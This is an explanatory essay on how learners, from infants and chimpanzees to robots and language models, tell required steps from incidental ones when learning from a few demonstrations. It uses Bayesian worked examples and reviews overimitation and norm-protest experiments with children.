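# Telling normative from incidental features when learning from a few demonstrations

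## What a single demonstration leaves open

Learning from demonstration means learning how to do a task by watching someone do it. Children pick up much of their culture this way, and engineers now train robots and language models on recorded movements or worked examples. A demonstration is one observed or recorded performance of the task. A feature is any property of the demonstration that an observer could describe, such as a step, the manner or order of the steps, the wording or the place. Some features are binding, or normative, because a rule, a convention or the teacher's intention requires the learner to reproduce them. Others are incidental, meaning that they happened to be present and the learner is free to drop them.

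Suppose a new shop worker watches a colleague handle one refund. The colleague checks the receipt, thanks the customer and uses the left-hand till. The shop may or may not require each of those things, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, from requiring all three to requiring none. The refund fits all eight, so it does not narrow the worker's hypothesis space, which is the researchers' term for the set of rules a learner can consider. A real refund has more than three features, and with ten there would be 1,024 possible rules.

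Office software now has the same problem. In July 2026 Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude model turn one recording of a user's screen into a reusable set of instructions. Sood (2026), in *Forget prompts*, compared repeated prompting to training a coworker who keeps forgetting the workflow. Anthropic's help page, *How to create custom skills*, advises users to talk while they record, since the screen alone can't show why someone skips a step or prefers one option to another. Liao (2026), in *Work2Skill*, describes the task as separating workflow rules from task-specific details. The method extracts written skills from 350 recorded demonstrations of desktop work, and AI models given such skills scored on average 3.11 to 10.54 points higher on two sets of computer tasks than the same models without them. Those averages are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the method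 mistook a detail for a rule.

### Four reasons for the same movement

A newcomer watches a colleague look at the receipt while processing a refund. The step may be causally necessary because the till stays shut until someone types in the receipt number. Perhaps the till opens regardless, but the shop's policy or custom requires the check. The colleague may already know what the receipt says and hold it up only to show the newcomer where to find the date. Or it may have been an idle glance. The colleague's movements are the same in all four cases, so a sharper recording would not help tell them apart. The cases differ in what would have happened if the colleague had skipped the step, or if nobody had been watching.

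*Tradition and invention* (Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse, 2022) describes Jain worshippers in India who place a flower on an idol. When anthropologists asked why, some spoke of spiritual knowledge blossoming, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and some said it meant nothing and was just what Jain worshippers do. Jagiello and colleagues argue that observers switch between two stances. In the instrumental stance, they expect each step to serve the outcome in a way they could discover. In the ritual stance, they accept that some steps don't, and copy them in order to belong. Small cues, such as a sequence that ends exactly where it started, affect which stance they take. But the theory explains how observers interpret an action, and they can be wrong about why a step is there.

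Causal necessity is the easiest status to test, because a learner can leave the step out and see whether the drawer still opens. When that is impractical, the demonstrator's intentions give a weaker clue. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) describes a toy with two buttons and a light. If someone stumbles into both buttons and the light comes on, a child can't tell whether one button would have been enough. If the person presses both on purpose, it is more likely that the toy needs both, and more likely still if the person is teaching, because a teacher would choose an informative demonstration.

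Watching several people can reveal a convention. The drawer opens without the step, yet one worker after another performs it, and somebody objects when a worker doesn't. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied this kind of inference in an online experiment with 200 Americans. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal and can return the tray or leave it. Participants thought a tray-returning norm was less likely if Bailey left the tray, but more likely again if a stranger then asked Bailey to take it back. Because a norm covers everybody present, while a desire belongs to one person, the stranger's behaviour is evidence about the norm Bailey faces.

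Tan and Ong built several models of this reasoning. For the tray story, the models' predictions correlated closely with people's answers (0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). But this is weak evidence, because even a model containing only personal desires reached 0.94. The models differed more on a second story, about littering, where the fullest model reached 0.93 and the desires-only model reached 0.77.

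A movement meant to inform the learner tends to look odd as a way of getting anything done. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed people a moving dot that stood for a walker seen from above, and asked how likely it was that the walker was trying to communicate. Winding paths in open space averaged 4.64 out of 7. The same paths averaged 2.99 when obstacles explained the detours, and a replication gave nearly the same averages. Repeating a movement also made it look more like a message, but Gelpi and Buchsbaum list repetition among the cues to a convention, so the newcomer could read a repeated movement either way. If the colleague was only pointing out the date, the newcomer should check dates but need not wave receipts.

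Nothing marks a feature as incidental. A learner concludes by elimination that it is, after seeing some demonstrations with the feature and some without it, where the refunds still work and nobody minds.

### Bayes' rule at the till

Bayes' rule quantifies this sort of evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability that the shop requires a given feature before the evidence is considered. The calculation is easier with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If the prior is 0.2 for each of the three features, the odds for each are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

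Next comes the question of how well each hypothesis predicts what the newcomer saw. If the shop requires the feature, it appears in every refund, with probability 1. If the feature is optional, it appears at its base rate *b*, the share of refunds in which staff would do it anyway. The sight of it is therefore 1/*b* times as probable under the requirement as without it, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by that ratio, once per demonstration:

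odds after *n* demonstrations = prior odds × (1/*b*)^*n*

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Suppose that few workers would study a receipt unless they had to (*b* = 0.1), that workers split evenly between two tills (*b* = 0.5), and that nearly all would thank customers anyway (*b* = 0.9).

| Feature | Base rate *b* | Before | After 1 refund | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
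| Checks the receipt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Uses the left-hand till | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Thanks the customer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

One refund is enough to make the receipt check look like a rule. The probability that saying thanks is a rule barely changes, since polite people would say it either way, and the newcomer would need 42 refunds in a row to get that probability above 0.95. The till is more worrying, because after three refunds the most probable of the eight rules is "check the receipt and use the left-hand till", at 0.49, ahead of "check the receipt" alone at 0.25. If the till was a coincidence, the newcomer has reached the wrong rule through a sound calculation.

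A learner can learn much faster from omissions. If staff always comply with requirements, a single refund without the receipt check shows that the check isn't required, no matter how many earlier refunds included it.

Small children seem to track base rates as well. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) analysed an earlier experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. The box held only discs for some children, half discs for others, and 18% discs for the rest. The children then had to pick, from three toys, the one Squirrel liked, and did this twice with different toys. On average, they picked the kind Squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of two when the box held only discs, 1.29 times when it held half, and 1.67 times when it held 18%, where guessing would give 0.67. A puppet grabbing blindly from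 the 18% box would draw five discs about once in 5,000 tries, so a preference explains the draw far better. When the box held only discs, drawing five is no evidence of a preference on the simplest model, and the children's lean towards the disc was too small to distinguish from guessing. The experiment concerns preferences rather than requirements, but the calculation takes the same form for both.

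### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation treats the features as independent and each refund as a fresh draw, which isn't true in a shop. If the receipt scanner sits beside the left-hand till, anyone who checks receipts will end up there, and the calculation will mistake a side effect of checking receipts for evidence that the till matters. If the rota puts this colleague on the left-hand till all day, the till's base rate for these refunds is 1, so the multiplier is 1, and no number of refunds will show whether the till matters.

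It also assumes that the newcomer knows the base rate, *b*. If the base rate for choosing the left-hand till was 0.5 but the newcomer thought it was 0.1, they would be 99.6% sure of the rule when the evidence justifies only 67% confidence.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) relaxes the assumption that demonstrators always comply. Its simulated agents learn norms by watching one another, and each expects the others to follow the shared norms most of the time, with some rate of violation. The same change can be applied to the refund example. Suppose staff forget a required receipt check in 5% of refunds. Each refund with the check then multiplies the odds that the check is required by 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5, and each one without it multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.9, or about 1/18. After three refunds with the check and then one without,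 the probability is 0.92, whereas it would be zero if we assumed that staff always complied.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A learner can copy an incidental feature of a demonstration or leave out a required one. A new shop worker who takes every customer to the left-hand till makes the first error, and one who gives a refund without checking the receipt makes the second. A learner can also make both errors in a single rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which OpenAI's o3 model had to work out, from a few examples, how a grey template determined a finished shape. The model's rule was to delete the most frequent colour. Grey happened to be the most frequent colour in every example, so the rule fitted them all, but it left out the template's actual role.

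The errors are rarely equally bad, so the most probable rule isn't always the one to act on. If the probability that thanking the customer is required is 0.26, it is still worth doing as long as leaving out a required thank-you is more than about three times as bad as saying a needless one, which it surely is. For the same reason, overimitation, or copying steps that are visibly unnecessary for the result, can be a sensible policy where steps take little effort and rules are hard to see.

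In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of each action. A reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each state or action. For example, it might give 10 points for a refund and 2 for a receipt check, and subtract 1 for each minute of queueing. A constraint rules out a state or action however much reward it would bring, as in "never refund without checking the receipt". On a quiet day, when a check takes one minute, a worker guided by these rewards behaves exactly like a worker under the constraint. If the check takes three minutes, it loses more points than it earns, and only the worker under the constraint still does it. A learner who has watched only quiet days can't tell whether the worker is following the rewards or the constraint.

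Language models can learn from demonstrations in two ways. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which Japan is paired with Tokyo and France with Paris, and the model must complete the pair for USA. Washington fits if the rule is "capital", and New York fits if it is "largest city". Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would have ruled out "capital", since neither city is one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and it does change the weights. Whatever the model learned from the examples, including incidental features, can then appear in later conversations that don't contain them.

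More examples don't always fix the copying error. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four open-weight language models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to single out one rule. Each input had seven or eight attributes, of which at most three or four mattered. When asked to state the rule, the models named between 6.56 and 7.50 attributes on average and never got the exact set. Their direct predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time, but predictions from their own stated rules were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance was 50%. So the models had learned something useful that they could not put into words. After being trained on both stating rules and predicting, a smaller model went from recovering none of the rules to recovering 97% of new ones of the same type.

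### Why the prior matters so much

With few demonstrations, a learner's conclusions depend heavily on its prior beliefs. In the earlier receipt-check example, three newcomers might start with priors of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. After one refund, their probabilities are 0.17, 0.71 and 0.91, so they still disagree widely. After three, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.996 and 0.999. For the thank-you, though, three refunds move the same priors only to 0.03, 0.26 and 0.58.

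Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, built a robot system for this problem that learns a task from one to three demonstrations. Its candidate explanations are short computer programs that specify goals, their order and any constraints. So many programs fit any one demonstration that they call the search "degenerate without a prior". As in the till example, the probability of an explanation is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of each demonstration if that explanation were true. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, proposes the programs, which brings in a rough sense of what people usually want. Planning software then scores how sensible the demonstrated movements would have been under each program. Success rates were 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 higher with three, than those of systems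 that planned with a vision-language model but lacked the scoring. Those systems had a similar source of common sense, so the gain is mostly evidence for the scoring.

A reasonable prior can still give the wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked the child for some food. Only 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds were broccoli, compared with 69% from 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children had too little evidence to give up the simpler hypothesis that everyone likes the same things. They simulated a learner that initially considered this hypothesis and its rival, that people's preferences differ, equally probable. The learner made the same switch from the first hypothesis to the second as it observed more of people's choices.

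## Children and the puzzle box: copying steps that do nothing

Infants can be selective about what they copy. In 2002 the psychologists György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. For some infants, she had a blanket loosely around her shoulders and her hands free. For the others, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket closed, which kept her hands busy. The infants got the lamp a week later. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands tried using their foreheads, against 21% of those who had seen her with busy hands. With only 27 infants, that is about 9 of 13 and 3 of 14.

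Psychologists call the usual explanation rational imitation, which Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) describe in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. Infants expect people to reach a goal in the most efficient way they can. If an adult uses her head when her hands are free, she must have a reason, so the infant tries it too. If her hands are busy, she uses her head because she can't use her hands, and an infant with free hands has no reason to copy her. On this reading, the way an adult does something matters if she could have done it differently. The reasoning resembles the receipt check at the till, because hardly anyone with free hands would press a lamp with their forehead by chance. But the result doesn't show that infants thought the forehead was required, since all of them also pressed the lamp with their hands.

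### Was it really about the hands?

At least two later studies found the original gap again. In Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), which tested 34 infants, 64.7% copied the action when the adult's hands were free and 23.5% when they were busy. The gap was much weaker when the adult neither looked at the infant nor spoke. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012), 10 of 14 infants copied the action when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were busy.

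Beisert and colleagues then tried a variation whose result counts against the rational reading. They suspected that an adult wrapped in a blanket is such an odd sight that infants pay less attention to what she does with her head. So for a third group, the adult wrapped herself up at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant by kicking. By the time she pressed the lamp with her head, the infants were used to the blanket and had seen plenty of evidence that her hands were busy. If infants reason about constraints, few should have copied her, but 11 of 15 did. A fourth group saw an adult whose hands were free, with two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction, and 8 of 15 copied her. That falls between the original two results and doesn't differ reliably from either, so the evidence for distraction comes mainly from the third group.

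Another explanation is posture. Infants usually plant their hands on the table to lean forward, so they may find the action easier to copy from someone whose hands are also on the table. Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering (2011) found that copying was common when the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table, even though her hands were occupied, and less common when she held her empty hands in the air. In a later experiment, they placed the lamp where infants could reach it without supporting themselves, and copying no longer differed between the conditions.

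Buttelmann and Zmyj dispute some of this evidence. In one of the posture experiments, a large button held the blanket closed, so the adult's hands were free but hidden. Infants who don't understand buttons may have assumed that her hands were busy. Posture also doesn't easily explain why infants who had got used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands weren't on the table.

Heimann and colleagues found almost no gap. Across two studies with 63 infants, 12 of 26 (46.2%) copied the forehead press when the adult's hands were visible, and 17 of 37 (45.9%) copied it when a blanket covered them. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 25 percentage points, so the result is hard to reconcile with the original gap of 48 points but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The adult in these studies didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the infants may not have understood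 why her hands were covered. It is fairly clear that infants can remember and repeat an odd way of doing something, but much less clear whether they first consider if the adult had a choice.

### A hole that leads nowhere

Three- and four-year-olds will copy steps even when they can see that those steps do nothing. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) was the first systematic test of this. The puzzle box had a bolt on top and a small door at the front, with a hole behind each. The demonstrator struck the bolt three times with a metal rod, pushed or dragged the bolt out of the way, and poked the rod into the top hole, where it hit a barrier. These steps did nothing to help get the reward. The demonstrator then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled the reward out of a tube.

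The box came in two versions, one opaque and one clear, that were otherwise identical. Anyone watching the clear box could see the barrier stop the rod. The tube was black in both versions, so nobody could simply aim for the reward.

Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched three demonstrations before their first try, and one more before each of the next two. Half started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, they repeated the procedure with the other box. Horner and Whiten then did the same with 16 children from Scottish nurseries, using a sticker as the reward. The table gives the median percentage of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

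| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59 | 6 |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8 | 0 |
| Children, opaque box first | 71 | 80 |
| Children, clear box first | 80 | 75 |

Copying every step makes sense with the opaque box, because the poke in the top hole might release a catch. The chimpanzees mostly dropped the poke once they could see that it didn't. Those that began with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box turned opaque, as if they remembered what was inside. Two further tests, each offering a choice between two rakes, suggest that they understood the problem. In one, they chose the rake that would touch the food on a median of 80% of trials. In the other, they chose the rake with no barrier in its way on 75%. They could also copy an arbitrary detail, since they tended to lift or slide the door as the demonstrator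 had.

The children's results barely differed between boxes. The median percentage of their rod insertions that went into the top hole was 80%. This figure is easy to misread as the share of children who copied the useless steps, which is how Zimmer (2005) reported it in the *New York Times*.

Horner and Whiten tried to discourage copying for its own sake. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study the experimenter told children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room. A hidden camera recorded the children. Most put the bolt and door back before calling the experimenter in, so they weren't leaving evidence that they had copied well.

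Still, the children had seen the same odd steps three times with no sign that they were a mistake. Horner and Whiten contrast their study with an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, in which three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator said "Oops". Horner and Whiten suggest that children copied the poke because it looked deliberate, even if they understood that it did nothing.

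### Training, hurry and a warning

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tested whether they could make children stop copying useless steps. They first trained each child by having an experimenter take toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers, adding a useless step for nearly all of them. For instance, he might tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container, he asked the child which actions he "had to do" and which were silly. He praised right answers, and for all but the last two containers he corrected wrong ones.

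The 63 children, aged three to five, then watched him take a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, again with a useless step. He told them they could get the turtle out however they wanted and left the room. Each child had a turn with two of three objects, which Lyons and colleagues call the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. Another 62 children had the same lesson but never saw anyone open the objects, and few of them bothered with the useless parts.

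Watching the adult multiplied the odds that a child would operate the useless part by 147 for the Puzzle Box, 22 for the Cage and 5 for the Dome. The children who had been best at spotting silly steps on a jar during the lesson were just as likely as the others to copy them on a new object.

For the second test, the experimenter announced that the study was over and gave the child a prize. He then pretended to remember that his assistant sometimes forgot to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check because he was in a rush. Copying didn't fall reliably on the Cage or the Dome. It did fall on the Puzzle Box, but the children still pulled out the useless bolt four times as often as the control group, with an odds ratio of 6.9. Together, those two figures imply that about 12% of the control children and about half of the hurried children pulled the bolt. Assuming the same control rate,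 the earlier odds ratio of 147 means that about 95% of the children pulled it in the first test.

Zimmer's daughter took part in an early version of this research. Before anyone had shown her how to open the box, she tore off its front, which was attached with Velcro, and grabbed the turtle. After a demonstration, she slid the bolt and tapped the box as the other children did. Lyons told Zimmer that children in a hurry still did all the steps, but faster.

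Twenty-nine other children got a warning. The experimenter said he might do something silly and extra, as he had with the feather, and that they should do only what they had to. They copied about as often as the unwarned children, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But the Puzzle Box comparison covered just 53 children and had a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if the warning had no effect. The warning seems not to have worked well, but it may have had some effect.

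### Do children think the bolt matters?

Lyons and colleagues call their explanation automatic causal encoding. When a child sees an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, the child automatically treats the action as information about how the object works. This is a good way to learn most of the time, because many everyday objects hide their workings and an adult who presses a switch usually has a reason. But when the adult deliberately does something pointless, the child takes that to be part of how the object works too. A later warning about silly steps doesn't help, because the child no longer sees the step as silly.

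If that is right, copying should stop when the child can't believe that the step has any physical effect. Lyons and colleagues tested this with an object they called the Igloo, which had two halves and a removable connector. The adult did something useless to one half and then took the turtle from the other. When the connector joined the halves, the odds of copying were about five times as high as when there was a gap between them. With the gap, children operated the useless part no more than the control group did. Infants as young as three months seem surprised when one object moves another without touching it, so children should find it very hard to believe that acting on one half affects the other across a gap. If they copied because of a general urge to copy adults, they should have behaved the same with or without the connector. But the test involved only 29 children, and the difference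 was barely significant (p = 0.04).

Lyons and colleagues (2011) later reported a second limit: the adult's action has to look intentional. They also found that children kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage.

Children copy some details of a demonstration and not others. On the Cage puzzle box, the useless step was turning a metal basket, and some children saw the adult turn it by an awkward handle near its centre. Of those who copied the turn, 78% used an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children record the changes an adult makes to an object and then feel free to make them in their own way. This is almost the reverse of the lamp experiment, where infants copied a strange way of doing something useful.

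The type of tool may matter too. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes a finding by Frick and colleagues that children copied a useless action less when it involved a different tool from the useful one. That fits a causal explanation quite well, since a rod that gets the reward out is easier to credit with other effects than a string that plays no part in getting it out.

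Other results are harder to reconcile with the view that children copy irrelevant steps because they think the steps are necessary. In one experiment by Speidel (2020), preschoolers watched a video of someone opening a puzzle box in two steps, and copied it. They then watched a four-step version with irrelevant actions added, and when they tried the same box again, they copied the extra steps. They had just seen the two-step method work, so they probably didn't think the box needed all four.

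*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used familiar objects, so children had little to work out about cause and effect. Still, 62% of them copied a useless action at least once, and copying became more common with age. Afterward, children who had copied an action rated it as sillier than children who hadn't. Lyons and colleagues were writing about unfamiliar objects, so their theory could still be right, but this result means that some children copy a step they know does nothing.

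### Grown-ups at the zoo

The laboratory setting may encourage copying. In *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues point out that a child may want to show the experimenter that they were paying attention. The objects are also toys, nobody is in a hurry, and poking the wrong hole does no harm. Hoehl and colleagues don't count copying on the opaque box as overimitation, because the child can't see that the poke is useless.

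For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) placed a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box using a sequence that included useless steps, read a note from inside it, laughed and moved on. Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of 121 people who hadn't seen the box opened performed any of them. Adults copied about as much as children, and everyone said afterwards that they hadn't realised they were in an experiment.

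This is strong evidence against the idea that people copy only to please an experimenter, though the study has weaknesses. The researchers recorded only visitors who opened the box, and they knew who had seen the demonstration when they noted the behaviour. Some adults meant for the demonstration group reached the box too early and ended up in the control group. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a gap between 84% and 15%.

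*Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* also found that adults copied irrelevant steps, even under time pressure and with money at stake, but fewer than half did so when they thought the demonstrator was just another participant. This seems to conflict with the zoo study, where the demonstrator was apparently just another visitor. But the tasks differed in an important way. Hoehl and colleagues classify the paper among studies whose participants couldn't tell that the steps were useless. The zoo visitors might also have assumed that someone who got the note out knew how the game worked.

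Children also seem to care who is demonstrating. *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* reports that they readily copy useless steps from adults but much less readily from other children. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of automatic causal encoding, because a bolt has the same effect whoever pulls it. The theory could still hold if children assume that adults know more about how things work.

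### Apes, dogs and the Congo Basin

The chimpanzee result has held up in other apes. Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is overimitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, showed visibly useless actions to 77 children and 46 bonobos. The children readily copied the actions, but none of the bonobos did. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that orangutans also drop a step once they can see it is irrelevant. Skipping useless steps is an efficient way to get food, but the same habit would make these apes poor at learning a custom that has no visible result.

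Humans may not be the only animals that copy useless actions. In experiments by Ludwig Huber and colleagues, about half of the pet dogs tested copied a useless action from their caregiver, but only a few copied it from a stranger. A dog's relationship with the demonstrator therefore seems to matter, which is a reason to take social explanations seriously in children too. Researchers have also reported that dogs copy selectively on tasks modelled on the lamp experiment, though Beisert and colleagues think simpler explanations based on attention may explain those results.

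Human groups also differ in how much they copy. Several studies have found children copying useless steps in other cultures, but Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, note that the non-Western groups in earlier studies had long histories of close contact with Western cultures. They gave a similar task to two neighbouring peoples in the Central African Republic, the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, and the Ngandu, who farm. Aka children copied few of the useless steps, and fewer than Aka adults did. If watching a deliberate action automatically led to copying, the children should have copied at least as much as the adults. Aka children may learn more by trying things out, or a plastic puzzle box and a foreign researcher may mean something different to them, but one experiment isn't enough to tell which.

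### Three taps or five

Whether a child counts as having copied depends on the researcher's definitions. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, October 2026) critiques the field's methods. Researchers often score an action only as present or absent, so if an adult taps a box three times, a child who taps once gets the same score as a child who taps three or five times. Many scoring schemes also ignore the order of the steps and how the child holds the tool.

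These details matter for working out which features a child took to be binding. If one child copies three taps exactly and another knocks on the box once, the first may think that the number matters, while the second has kept only the idea of tapping. Both would get the same yes-or-no score. Marin and colleagues mention bowing in Japan, where the right angle depends on the occasion, and prayers that people must repeat a set number of times. A child who learned the general idea of such a practice but missed the detail would have got it wrong.

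Their second complaint is about what adults say during the test. When children ask questions, researchers often reply with a stock phrase such as "do it however you want" or "go ahead and try it out". A child could hear the first as permission to skip steps, or as a hint that the researcher doesn't care about speed. Lyons and colleagues used almost the same words before leaving the room. Their control group, which hadn't seen the demonstration, rarely touched the useless parts, so the phrase can't explain the copying by itself. It could still have raised or lowered the rate of copying, as could unscripted replies, which researchers seldom report.

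Rewards add more uncertainty, because a child who badly wants a sticker may work differently from one who doesn't, and it isn't always clear whether the child gets to keep it. Marin and colleagues also point out that nearly all the tasks end in something visible, such as a toy coming out of a box. Many rituals don't, so puzzle boxes may be a poor guide to how children learn them. The critique contains no new experiment, so it doesn't show how much these choices have distorted past results. The zoo study used no scripted prompts and still found plenty of copying, which suggests that the basic effect is real even if the exact rates are unreliable.

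### One bolt, several beliefs

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe several explanations that are still under consideration. A child may pull the bolt because they think the box won't open otherwise. They may want to be like the adult, or think this is the proper way to do it. Or they may copy everything for now and plan to drop the unnecessary parts later. A child could also reason that a knowledgeable teacher wouldn't have included the step without a reason. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same child, and their relative importance could change as the child learns more. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, for instance, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, and favoured the kind ones only after they realised the task had more than one solution.

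All of these children pull the bolt, so you can't tell which of them thinks the step is required by counting how many do it. The child who wrongly believes that pulling the bolt helps open the box should be surprised when the box opens without that step. The child who wants to be like the adult should care more about who gave the demonstration, and the child who thinks pulling the bolt is the proper way should object when somebody else doesn't pull it.

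## Children who correct a puppet for leaving out a step

If a child thinks that tapping a box is part of a game, she should object when a puppet opens the box without tapping it. Even though the box is open, she would think the puppet had played the game wrong, much as a footballer who carries the ball over the goal line hasn't scored.

Psychologists test whether a child regards a step as binding by seeing whether the child objects when a puppet leaves it out. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, trace the method to a 2008 experiment by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello. An adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game, and a puppet then did something different with the same objects. The children, especially the three-year-olds, objected if the puppet was supposed to be playing the game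 but not if it did the same thing outside the game, so they weren't objecting to the movement alone.

A more direct approach is to ask children why they do the useless step, as Kenward, Karlsson and Persson did with five-year-olds in *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning* (2011). According to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, only 10% of the children who went on to copy the step gave a reason to do with how the object worked, and the other 90% couldn't justify it at all. That is good evidence against mistaken causal belief, but weaker evidence for norms, because a child who can't explain a step might be following a rule or might simply trust that the adult had a reason. In a 2012 follow-up, Kenward found that preschoolers also criticised someone else for leaving the step out. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013),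 in *Why do children overimitate?*, call this the first evidence of its kind for the norm-learning account, which holds that children copy a useless step because they take it to be an essential part of a conventional activity.

### Daxing, or ringing the bells

Keupp and colleagues then tested whether they could change how binding a step seemed without changing the step. Forty-eight three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds each played three games. In one, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which had no effect, and then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell.

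For half the children, the adult presented the sequence as a method. She first showed them the bell ringing, then said she would show them something else, "daxing", and went through the whole sequence twice. For the other half, she presented it as a way to reach a goal. These children saw the same two demonstrations, but nobody had shown them the bell beforehand, and the adult said only that she was going to ring the bells. After each child had a turn, the puppet announced that it would dax or ring the bells. It played twice, once with the useless step and once without, and rang the bell both times.

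Keupp and colleagues counted a protest only if the child told the puppet what to do or used words like "must", so a bare "No!" didn't count. Children protested in 29% of the rounds in which the puppet skipped the useless step, and about half of them did so at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included it. Protest was more common after the method demonstration than after the goal demonstration, even when the researchers counted only protests made after the bell had rung. The effect was small, though, with the framing explaining roughly 4% of the variation in protest, or 6% for protests after the bell.

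After each turn, the adult also asked whether the puppet had played correctly. Five-year-olds called the full sequence correct and the shortened one incorrect more often than the 25% expected from guessing, whichever demonstration they had seen. Three-year-olds did no better than guessing. Keupp and colleagues suspect that the question was too hard for them, since children of that age often do things they can't yet put into words.

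These results fit poorly with the theory that children automatically take every deliberate action to be causally necessary. The children took a second turn after watching the puppet succeed without the useless step, and all but one still copied the step in at least one game. The useless part was also physically separate from the main apparatus, and a similar gap had stopped children from copying in the earlier Igloo experiment.

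But the norm-learning account also has a problem. The framing changed how often children protested but didn't reliably change how often they copied. If children copied because they believed in a rule, those who saw the goal demonstration should have copied less. Keupp and colleagues suggest that these children saw the useless step as the adult's personal habit, like a footballer's dance after a goal, which is fun to copy but not required. That is plausible, but it means that much of the copying had nothing to do with rules.

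### The same omission under two names

Nearly every child copied in the 2013 experiment, so the framing could make little difference. Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, tried to fix this by first showing children some "extra and silly" actions on other containers. They also gave every child the same demonstration and varied only the request that followed it.

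In one task, the adult put two loose pieces into a puzzle. She then said she was going to dax, performed a useless action, and freed another piece from under a transparent cup. Later she asked the child either to dax or to find a puzzle piece. Each of the 32 children, aged about three and a half to five and a half, got both kinds of request in different tasks. They performed the useless action in 74% of tasks when she asked them to dax and in 29% when she asked for the result. Of the 29 children with complete data, 16 never performed it when she asked only for the result. In six of the 17 cases where a child did, the child had understood the task differently and explained that they were daxing.

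So the children could separate the useless step from the useful one and tell when the useless one mattered. They had never seen anyone free a piece from a cup without the useless action, so they had to work out the shorter version themselves.

A second experiment applied the protest test to 30 other children. The puppet always left out the useless action. For half the children, it said it was going to dax, and for the others, it said it wasn't going to dax, just collect a puzzle piece. Seven of 15 children in the first group protested at least once, compared with two of 15 in the second. Keupp and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.11. The difference is in the same direction as in the copying experiment, which provides much stronger evidence.

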